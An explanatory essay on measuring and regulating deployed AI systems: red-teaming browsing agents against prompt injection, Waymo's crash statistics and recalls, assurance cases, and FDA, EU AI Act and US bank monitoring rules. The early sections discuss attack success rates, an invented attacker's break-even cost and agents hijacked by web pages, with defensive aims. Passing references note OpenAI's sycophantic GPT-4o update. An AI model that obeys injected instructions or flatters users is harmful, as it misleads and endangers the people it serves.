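NIST recommends using red teams to try to find new attacks before criminals do, continually updating guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks too expensive for attackers.

If Vassilev's conclusion were true for every useful system, no update would ever be the last one needed. This would not show that updates help, since an updated policy is also finite and the theorem would apply to it too. Vassilev writes only that old attacks may stop working against a new policy. The theorem also does not establish how often attacks succeed. It would hold equally for an agent that obeys half of malicious pages and for one that obeys one in a trillion, though an operator would treat these two agents very differently.

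The experiments support NIST's advice much better than the argument from Gödel does. CAISI's new attacks showed that test results go out of date, and the lower attack success rates for newer models suggest that developers can make progress.

### What failed attacks can show

Red-teaming cannot prove that an agent has no remaining flaws, even when every attack fails. But if testers record how much effort they spent as well as which attacks succeeded, operators can learn how hard any remaining flaws are to find.

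One useful measure is how quickly testers discover new kinds of weakness. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see, gives the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind:

(kinds found exactly once) / (number of attempts).

Suppose 10,000 attempts reveal 40 kinds of weakness, 12 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about 0.12%. If only two kinds turn up exactly once in a later round of the same size, the estimate falls to 0.02%.

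In Gray Swan's competition, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts for all 13 models, with no sign that attacks were running out. But the count included near-copies, such as 63 successful attacks from one participant that differed only slightly and together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Participants may therefore have found new kinds of attack more slowly even as the total kept rising. Only a count of distinct weaknesses would show whether they did.

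A falling discovery rate can also mean that the testers are tired, the prizes are too small or everyone is trying the same ideas. The estimate holds only if future attempts resemble past ones, so a new technique can invalidate it. Bringing in testers who have not seen the earlier attacks is a good check. If they also find little, the fall is more likely due to the agent than to the testers.

The cost of an attack is closer to what matters in practice, because most criminals want to make a profit. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop, works on 1% of the agents that visit a malicious page and earns $50 each time it works. Each visit earns the attacker 50 cents on average, so the attacker breaks even after 20,000 visits, which takes four days at 5,000 visits a day. If the developer blocks the attack after two days, the attacker loses $5,000. Halving the success rate would double the time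 to break even to eight days.

These figures are invented, but they show why the time from discovery to repair deserves as much attention as the success rate. They also show why attacks that work on several models are a particular problem, since each additional model adds victims at no extra development cost. Gray Swan's competition paid less than $5 in prize money per successful attack. Participants' unpaid time would raise the true cost, but probably not enough to deter an organised gang. Cost also doesn't deter a government that wants one particular person's files.

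An operator can use these measures to set an acceptance criterion. For example, the operator might give testers who know the agent's current defences 25 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and keep the agent in use only if they can make it take a seriously harmful action in no more than one scenario. The operator would repeat the test every three months with new attacks, and whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change.

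Restricting the agent's permissions limits the damage from attacks that testers haven't found. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, give it narrow instructions, and carefully read its requests for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email. As with the sepsis alarm, people who approve dozens of harmless requests every day may stop reading them. Logging out is more dependable, because an agent with no access to the user's email account can't send a resignation letter from it, whatever instructions a web page contains.

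## Robotaxis: a strong average record and rare failures

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, calculates that through June 2026 its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. Its figures imply about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023, and 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death instead of 58. Waymo still withdrew its cars from freeways twice in 2026. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents them from causing accidents there, just as logging an AI agent out of email prevents it from sending messages.

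### How the crash comparison works

Waymo gets data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records for the same areas. It counts injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault, and divides by the miles driven.

The human crash rate needs several corrections. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which gives 3.77 per million miles. Without this correction, the human rate would be 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

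Another correction, which Waymo makes, is to count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Most collisions involve only one robotaxi, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the figure of one crash per 200 miles would make the fleet look twice as bad as it is.

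*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving vehicles between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, close to the company's own result.

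The size of the advantage depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an allowance for unreported crashes and reflects the busy streets where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues' figure covers police-reported crashes across a wider region that includes Oakland. Based on Waymo's own count of its injury crashes in the city, its rate is still 47% lower than the lower human rate. The evidence that Waymo's cars have a lower injury-crash rate is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the 82% figure.

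Teoh and colleagues list further limits. Their judgements of the crash reports were subjective, and they relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes they analysed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. They caution that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe".

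### Passing school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

The cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive past to get out of its way. The old feature and the new prediction method caused this only in combination. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had similarly each looked harmless on their own.

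Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, but the company recognised it as part of a pattern only later. That same month, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The company sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November and decided in December to file a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fix sufficient and so refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school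 districts.

The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin school district had used cameras on its buses to document 23 of them, according to Education Week (2026). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes one on 12 January. The car at first responded correctly, stopping and asking a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

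In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said every car had it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### Driving into freeway closures

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events the next day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The American Bazaar (2026) reports that the company then restricted freeway driving in Phoenix while it worked on a fix.

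Waymo cars elsewhere continued to drive on freeways. On 18 May, seven of them drove between lane closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June to update their software.

The cars later returned to freeways, but the update had not solved the problem. On 5 November, three entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On Highway 280, a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action, according to Paoletto's *California bans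 Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It also issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Hale (2026) wrote in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that in late November Waymo still had no final fix for the freeway fault.

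| Failure | First known event | First major response | Who acted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | Software fix from 5 November | Waymo | 44 days |
| Closed ramps, Phoenix | 11 April 2026 | Review from 20 April, then local freeway limits | Waymo | At least 9 days |
| Closed lanes, Bay Area | 18 May 2026 | All freeway driving suspended | Waymo | 1 day |
| Closed lanes, Highway 101 | 5 November 2026 | Ban from California freeways | State regulator | 6 days |

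Restrictions came much faster than repairs, but the one in Phoenix was too narrow because the fault did not depend on anything local, such as the design of Arizona's signs. The Bay Area incidents showed this four weeks later.

### Why the average hides these faults

None of these events affects the 82% figure, which covers injury crashes on surface streets. The school-bus violations and construction-zone incursions caused no such crashes. The incursions also happened on freeways, which Waymo excludes because it has driven too few miles there to make a comparison.

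If one of the school-bus violations had killed a child, Waymo's average record would barely have changed. The number of crashes with a serious injury or death would have risen from 3 to 4, and Waymo's advantage on that measure would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

Human drivers also pass school buses, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often they do before deciding on the recall. On average, the cars may well be better than people at this too. People mostly make their mistakes separately, but when a fleet's shared software misreads a situation, every car that meets that situation may make the same mistake until someone notices. A single update can then correct all the cars, provided engineers have found the right cause.

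### How many miles without a failure are enough

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

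p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the 2.3% bound mentioned earlier for a browsing agent that resisted attacks in all 129 scenarios.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers cause or suffer 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, a company would need

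3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

Driving 271.3 million miles, a total close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, does not mean Waymo has nearly passed their test. Waymo counts deaths among serious crashes rather than reporting them separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison. The national death rate also covers rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's published record is from city streets.

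The study by Teoh and colleagues gives a closer comparison. Human drivers in the same regions, excluding freeways, were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles Waymo's cars drove in the study. Waymo's cars were in none, but human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time (e^−1.1 = 0.33), so the result is encouraging but very weak evidence about deaths.

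The rule also assumes independent trials. If 1,000 cars drive correctly past the same well-marked closure, that gives little more information than one car would about how the cars will handle a closure with different signs. A company's cars can quickly accumulate millions of miles and still encounter few kinds of construction zone.

### Why new software weakens old evidence

The safety record of one software release may not apply to the next, because the rule of three assumes a fixed failure rate and a new release may have a different one. The faulty release of August 2025 was in wide use for about seven weeks before the fix. If Waymo's fleet drove 4 million miles a week, that comes to about 28 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the release's own record could only have shown that its rate was below about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, which is ten times the national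 figure.

Pooling all releases gives a larger sample, but it can hide a bad release. Suppose Waymo's cars had driven 260 million miles at their present injury-crash rate and then the last 11.3 million, on a new release, at the human rate. The total would be about 217 injury crashes, still 79% fewer than human drivers would have over the same distance. That reduction is only three percentage points smaller than the present one, even though the new release would be no safer than human drivers.

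Waymo acknowledges that it pools data across software releases, but argues that dividing the data would leave too few crashes for reliable comparisons, that recent miles make up most of the total anyway, and that researchers pool data the same way to study automatic emergency braking. These are good reasons to use the pooled figure to estimate the service's effect on road safety so far, but they don't make it evidence that next month's software is safe. Most releases probably change little, so the old miles are still relevant, but someone has to explain why they apply to the new version.

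### Building an assurance case

An assurance case makes that explanation explicit. It begins with a claim, such as "the car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus retracts its stop arm". The argument breaks the claim into parts that must all hold, and each part needs evidence, such as simulations, track tests or road records. The case also states the car's operating limits, including roads, speeds and weather, called the operational design domain.

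The UL 4600 standard adds the safety performance indicators described at the start, which can reveal a false assumption before anyone gets hurt. Some of these indicators could be based on Waymo's failures.

| Assumption | What happened | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays stopped for a school bus | A new release made some cars drive on | Buses passed with the stop arm out, per 1,000 encounters |
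| Remote assistants answer correctly | An assistant said "No" about an active school bus | Share of answers that a second reviewer rejects |
| The car recognises freeway closures | Cars drove past signs and between cones | Entries into closures listed by road authorities |
| The car obeys police | A car tried to pass officers holding back traffic | Police instructions ignored, per 1,000 encounters |

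Miles driven help little in setting these thresholds. By the rule of three, a company that wants to show that its cars pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses needs about 3,000 encounters with no violation, and another 3,000 after any release that could affect this behaviour. It can create many of these encounters in simulation or on a test track, but then has to check that they resemble those on real streets. For example, the car in the January incident would have passed any test in which the simulated assistant always gave the right answer.

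Operators also need data that doesn't depend on how the car's software interprets the road, because a car that fails to recognise a road closure may not record that it entered one. Cameras on school buses, lists of planned roadworks and police reports can reveal mistakes that the software missed.

When an indicator crosses its threshold, tightening the operating limits is often the quickest response. Waymo did this in spring 2026 to deal with flooded roads. On faster roads, its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By 20 April, every affected car had stricter weather limits and new maps, while Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). Tighter limits reduce service, and they work only if the operator can reliably tell when a car is about to cross them.

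### Waymo's safety case and live updates

Waymo outlines a safety case whose goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk". The company divides the possible hazards into categories, sets acceptance criteria, and tests every candidate release against those criteria. The tests cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the operations around it, such as remote assistance. The safety case also includes an independent analysis of whether this process is appropriate. Once the cars are in service, Waymo uses the crash record to check that the process works.

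This structure is right and addresses the problem of new software. But the outline gives no numerical criteria and no results for any release, so an outsider can't tell whether the August 2025 release met criteria that didn't cover school buses or passed a test that failed to reproduce the fault. Waymo also argues that good crash results build confidence that the process will work as well in new areas. The results do support that for ordinary collisions on city streets, but Waymo used the same process to approve the release that drove past school buses and to return cars to freeways before they could reliably recognise closures.

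Some researchers want to apply these methods to the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that links the claims in a safety case to indicators like those in UL 4600. When the system or the data change, the software would help developers find and revise the affected claims. The researchers demonstrated the idea on a template for a safety case about cyberattack capabilities, not on a model in use. They acknowledge that the original argument still has to be correct, particularly where the possible harm is severe.

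Live data may help less with such models than with cars. A robotaxi fleet encounters school buses every day, so an indicator can show a problem within weeks. A model's developer wants to prevent even the first catastrophic cyberattack, so it has to monitor substitutes, such as how often users ask for help with hacking. Live data does not confirm that these substitutes would rise before an attack.

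Indicators also cover only the assumptions that someone has written down. Before August 2025, an engineer would have needed unusual foresight to list the assumption that a feature for letting buses through would not make the car pass them. An indicator that counted how often the car passed a bus with its stop arm out would have caught the fault without anyone predicting its cause. Monitoring outcomes as well as suspected causes is therefore safer.

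A long safe record can also make people careless about the safety case. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. It found that they had treated the work as paperwork and missed serious fire hazards. An 82% reduction in injury crashes could encourage the same assumption, so reviewers of a robotaxi's safety case should look first for conditions that its safe miles did not include.

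## What regulators require after deployment

California's motor vehicle regulator could bar Waymo's cars from freeways within days because driverless cars need its permission to operate. Few AI systems have a regulator with such direct control, and the rules that apply depend on what the system does and where. The table compares the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) rules for medical devices, the European Union's AI Act and US supervisors' guidance to banks on models. Under the AI Act, a provider is a company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

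| | US medical devices | EU high-risk systems | US banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Effects of planned changes; deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Whatever suits the model's risk |
| Who measures | The manufacturer; hospitals also report deaths and serious injuries | The provider, with information from users | The bank, even for models it buys |
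| What triggers action | A failed test, a change outside the plan or a reportable event | A risk to health, safety or rights, or a serious incident | Thresholds that the bank sets |
| Who can order a change or withdrawal | The FDA | National authorities | Supervisors, for unlawful, unsafe or unsound practices |

### Medical devices: agreeing on changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The maker of an AI model may want to retrain it several times a year. In 2022 Congress gave legal force to a faster route, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application.

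The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts:

1. A description of each change, such as retraining the model on images from a new scanner.
2. A protocol for collecting the data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria for the test.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Assessing the changes together matters because several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one, as they did in OpenAI's sycophantic update.

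An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised with such a plan in February 2020. The software shows a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA's rules for this type of device require a protocol that specifies how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For changes within the protocol, the maker must also set out the metrics, acceptance criteria and methods of analysis. This commits the maker to a pass mark before it sees how the new model performs. OpenAI had not set one in advance when its testers and its A/B test disagreed.

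A pass mark gives less protection if the maker can keep trying, because the chance of a lucky pass grows with each attempt, just as the chance of a false alarm grows with each weekly test. If a retrained model that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing, ten such models, each tested on fresh data, have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or makes the test harder with each one.

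Plans also cover only the changes a manufacturer chooses to make. If a hospital starts treating different patients, an unchanged model can perform worse without breaching its plan. The FDA's other rules deal mainly with harm that has occurred. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. The FDA can order a recall if serious harm or death is reasonably likely.

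This system works best when a failure is obvious. When an alarm misses a case of sepsis, the patient looks like any other patient with sepsis, and staff may never suspect the software. Some software also escapes the rules, as when version 1 of Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation.

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) quotes the agency's interest in "identifying and managing performance drift", including ways to detect changes in inputs and outputs. The FDA said the request built on an advisory committee meeting in November 2024. Knobbe Martens' *How to Measure Performance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports the FDA's view that current evaluation methods cannot predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. Covington's *FDA Requests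 Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the agency considers ongoing, systematic monitoring increasingly relevant. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. A request for comment creates no duties, but this one was an admission that the FDA did not yet know which methods to require.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or form part of a medical device. Four of its articles, described here as enacted in 2024, deal with how a system performs in use.

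Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider has to state the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, against specific attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to fool the model. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider has to limit the risk that it trains on its own biased outputs. But the article sets no minimum accuracy and does not specify which errors count most. If 4% of patients had sepsis, a provider could declare 96% accuracy for an alarm that never sounds, though a regulator could object that this is not appropriate.

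Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, following a written plan. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider usually has 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 for the most disruptive incidents.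 In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on these reports, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

Article 72 is meant to catch a decline before it does harm, while Article 73 takes effect only afterwards. Suppose a hospital alarm begins to miss twice as many patients, but doctors happen to catch every case it misses. The provider's monitoring should reveal the problem, yet there may be no serious incident to report. National authorities can act before an incident by ordering a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk, but they depend largely on providers and users for information about such risks.

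### New dates and a missing template

Most of these duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
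|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as recruitment or credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the examples of credit and medical devices come from the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

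The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists them as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of systems built into products. This reading is possible because White & Case describes the postponement as covering most duties in Chapter III of the Act, and these two articles are in Chapter IX. But Article 72 is meant to let providers check whether their systems still meet the requirements of Chapter III, such as Article 15. If those requirements don't bind such products until 2028, providers who must monitor them now have little to check them against.

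Providers also lack a template for the monitoring plan. The original *Article 72* gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to adopt a binding one. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to drop the standard plan and give providers more flexibility. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the Commission must instead publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. This leaves providers of stand-alone systems three months to adapt their plans before the December deadline.

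A grace period may also weaken the Act's effect on older systems. Most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that lets an old model drift could therefore avoid duties that a competitor takes on by rebuilding its model. The exemption spares companies the cost of documenting old products, but it suits AI poorly because a system can get worse without any change in its design.

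### Banks: from annual reviews to judgement

US bank supervisors have dealt with ageing models for much longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. It advised banks to review each model at least once a year, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and have independent experts challenge it. Banks and their suppliers relied heavily on the guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

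On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the earlier guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps the main ideas. Banks should test a model before use, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and monitor whether changes in customers, products or markets have made it less reliable. If the model deviates too far from what the bank expected, the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding it.

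SR 26-2 warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if people misuse it. It also advises banks to look at their models together, because models that share data or assumptions may fail at the same time. Banks should also monitor models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code and training data secret.

The guidance no longer prescribes an annual review, and the frequency now depends on the model and how much the bank relies on it. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before it finishes validating it, provided it takes precautions such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The supervisors expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

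Regulators also say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. They can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model management. A bank that never checks its credit model therefore risks regulatory action if the neglect endangers the bank, but not for the neglect alone.

The guidance's largest gap is in a footnote, which excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank uses a statistical model to flag suspicious payments and an agent to answer complaints and issue refunds, the guidance covers the model but not the agent, even though only the agent could be hijacked by an instruction hidden in a customer's email. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would ask banks about their use of generative AI and AI agents.

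*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that bankers now have to work out the risks of agents by themselves. Another opinion article there, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the exclusion, arguing that the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework and pointing out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply. It adds that SR 11-7 was designed to prevent the use of bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models.

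The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI and does not imply that a system surpasses humans. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge a system by the harm it could do and how freely it can act, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stronger controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents.

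Under the OCC's framework, assurance means evidence that controls continue to work, including testing, audits and checks on suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. This improves on rules that mention only accuracy, but the framework creates no enforceable requirements, and its suggestions are often worded with "may" and "could".

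Examiners can give such guidance some force by raising it, because a bank with no answer has a reason to find one before the next visit. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners now ask about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in every routine examination. Some politicians want firmer rules. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), state attorneys general have urged Congress to take the opposite approach to AI agents from that of the federal agencies. In October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat called on supervisors to scrap recent limits on their own power to criticise banks, Law360 reported in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

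### The AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more demanding. It calls for all AI in safety-critical or homeland security uses to be secure, robust and "instrumented to detect performance shifts", and to raise an alert at signs of attacks such as data poisoning. To meet this goal, which covers both drift and compromise, a power grid operator, for example, would have to monitor its AI in use as well as test it before purchase.

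CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* notes that the plan does not define "safety-critical" or propose new spending. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the plan applies mainly to the government rather than to companies. Its other testing proposals are also modest: NIST is to publish guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate their own systems, officials and researchers are to meet at least twice a year, and regulators should explore the use of evaluations "over time".

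There is little evidence that the plan's passage on detecting performance shifts has changed what operators do. The clearest federal duty predates the plan and comes from M-25-21, an April 2025 White House memorandum that gave agencies a year to introduce minimum practices for high-impact AI, including ongoing monitoring. Agencies have to stop using a system that does not comply unless they grant it a waiver. The security agencies' guidance on data poisoning also predates the plan and is only advice.

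NIST's report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* came out eight months after the plan, but it draws on workshops held in April and May 2025. It cites the plan for the phrase "human flourishing", not for the passage on performance shifts. The banking guidance of April 2026 even moves in the opposite direction by leaving out the newest kinds of AI, though banks may not count as safety-critical.

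### What practitioners told NIST

For that report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also collected 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted quotations from the workshops and the papers into six kinds of monitoring. The last column applies each kind to a sepsis alarm.

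| Kind of monitoring | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system works as intended | Share of sepsis cases caught |
| Operational | Whether the service runs reliably | Scores that arrive late or not at all |
| Human factors | How people interact with it | Share of alerts that nurses dismiss |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Unexplained changes to the model file |
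| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and standards | Changes outside an authorised plan |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Deaths from sepsis across a region |

Participants agreed that monitoring was necessary but said they lacked trusted standards and guidelines for it. One said that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, or what to do after a tool found an anomaly. Companies that wanted to build one monitoring platform for all their systems found that each use needed its own metrics.

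For functionality, people mostly knew what they wanted to measure but not which method to use, while for compliance they were mainly unsure what to measure. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop quotations than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have neglected a problem practitioners face. For example, most studies of the sepsis alarm report an AUROC, but few report how nurses respond to it.

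Poor information sharing makes all of this harder. A developer often doesn't know how customers use its model, and customers can't inspect the model's inner workings. AI incident databases use different criteria, and participants complained that the databases rely heavily on news coverage. Some employees also use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't monitor.

The report collects opinions without testing any methods, so it can't show which ones work. Methods do exist despite the lack of standards. For example, the betting scores described earlier come with a mathematical limit on false alarms. But nobody has settled which method a hospital or bank should use, how quickly it should detect a problem, or what evidence should satisfy a regulator. NIST's own summary, *New Report*, lists how often to monitor as an open question.

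### What a vague duty achieves

A duty to monitor has some value even without agreed methods. It makes a named organisation responsible, gives users a place to send complaints and leaves records for investigators. But two companies can both comply while one protects people much better than the other.

Suppose two companies each run a model that handles 1,000 cases a week, and each can label 1,000 cases a year. One labels them all in a single annual check. The other labels 250 every quarter and investigates if it finds 20 or more errors. At a random time, the error rate rises from 5% to 10%, which causes 50 extra errors a week.

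| | Annual check | Quarterly check |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average delay before detection | 26 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Extra errors before detection | 1,300 | 400 |

The quarterly check detects the rise on the first attempt about 88% of the time and raises a false alarm about 3% of the time when nothing has changed. It costs the same and prevents about 900 errors. The annual check estimates the error rate more precisely, so judging the schedules only by the quality of each test would favour the annual one, even though it is worse overall.

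A duty to report incidents can also make the more careful provider look worse. Suppose two providers each have 40 serious failures a year. One finds and reports 32 of them, while the other finds and reports four. A regulator who compares the reported totals will investigate the first provider.

Reports from users offer a way to correct this. Suppose users of the first provider's system independently notice ten failures, eight of which are among the 32 that the provider found. The provider has then found 80% of the failures that users know about. If it found the same share of all failures, the total is

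32 / 0.8 = 40.

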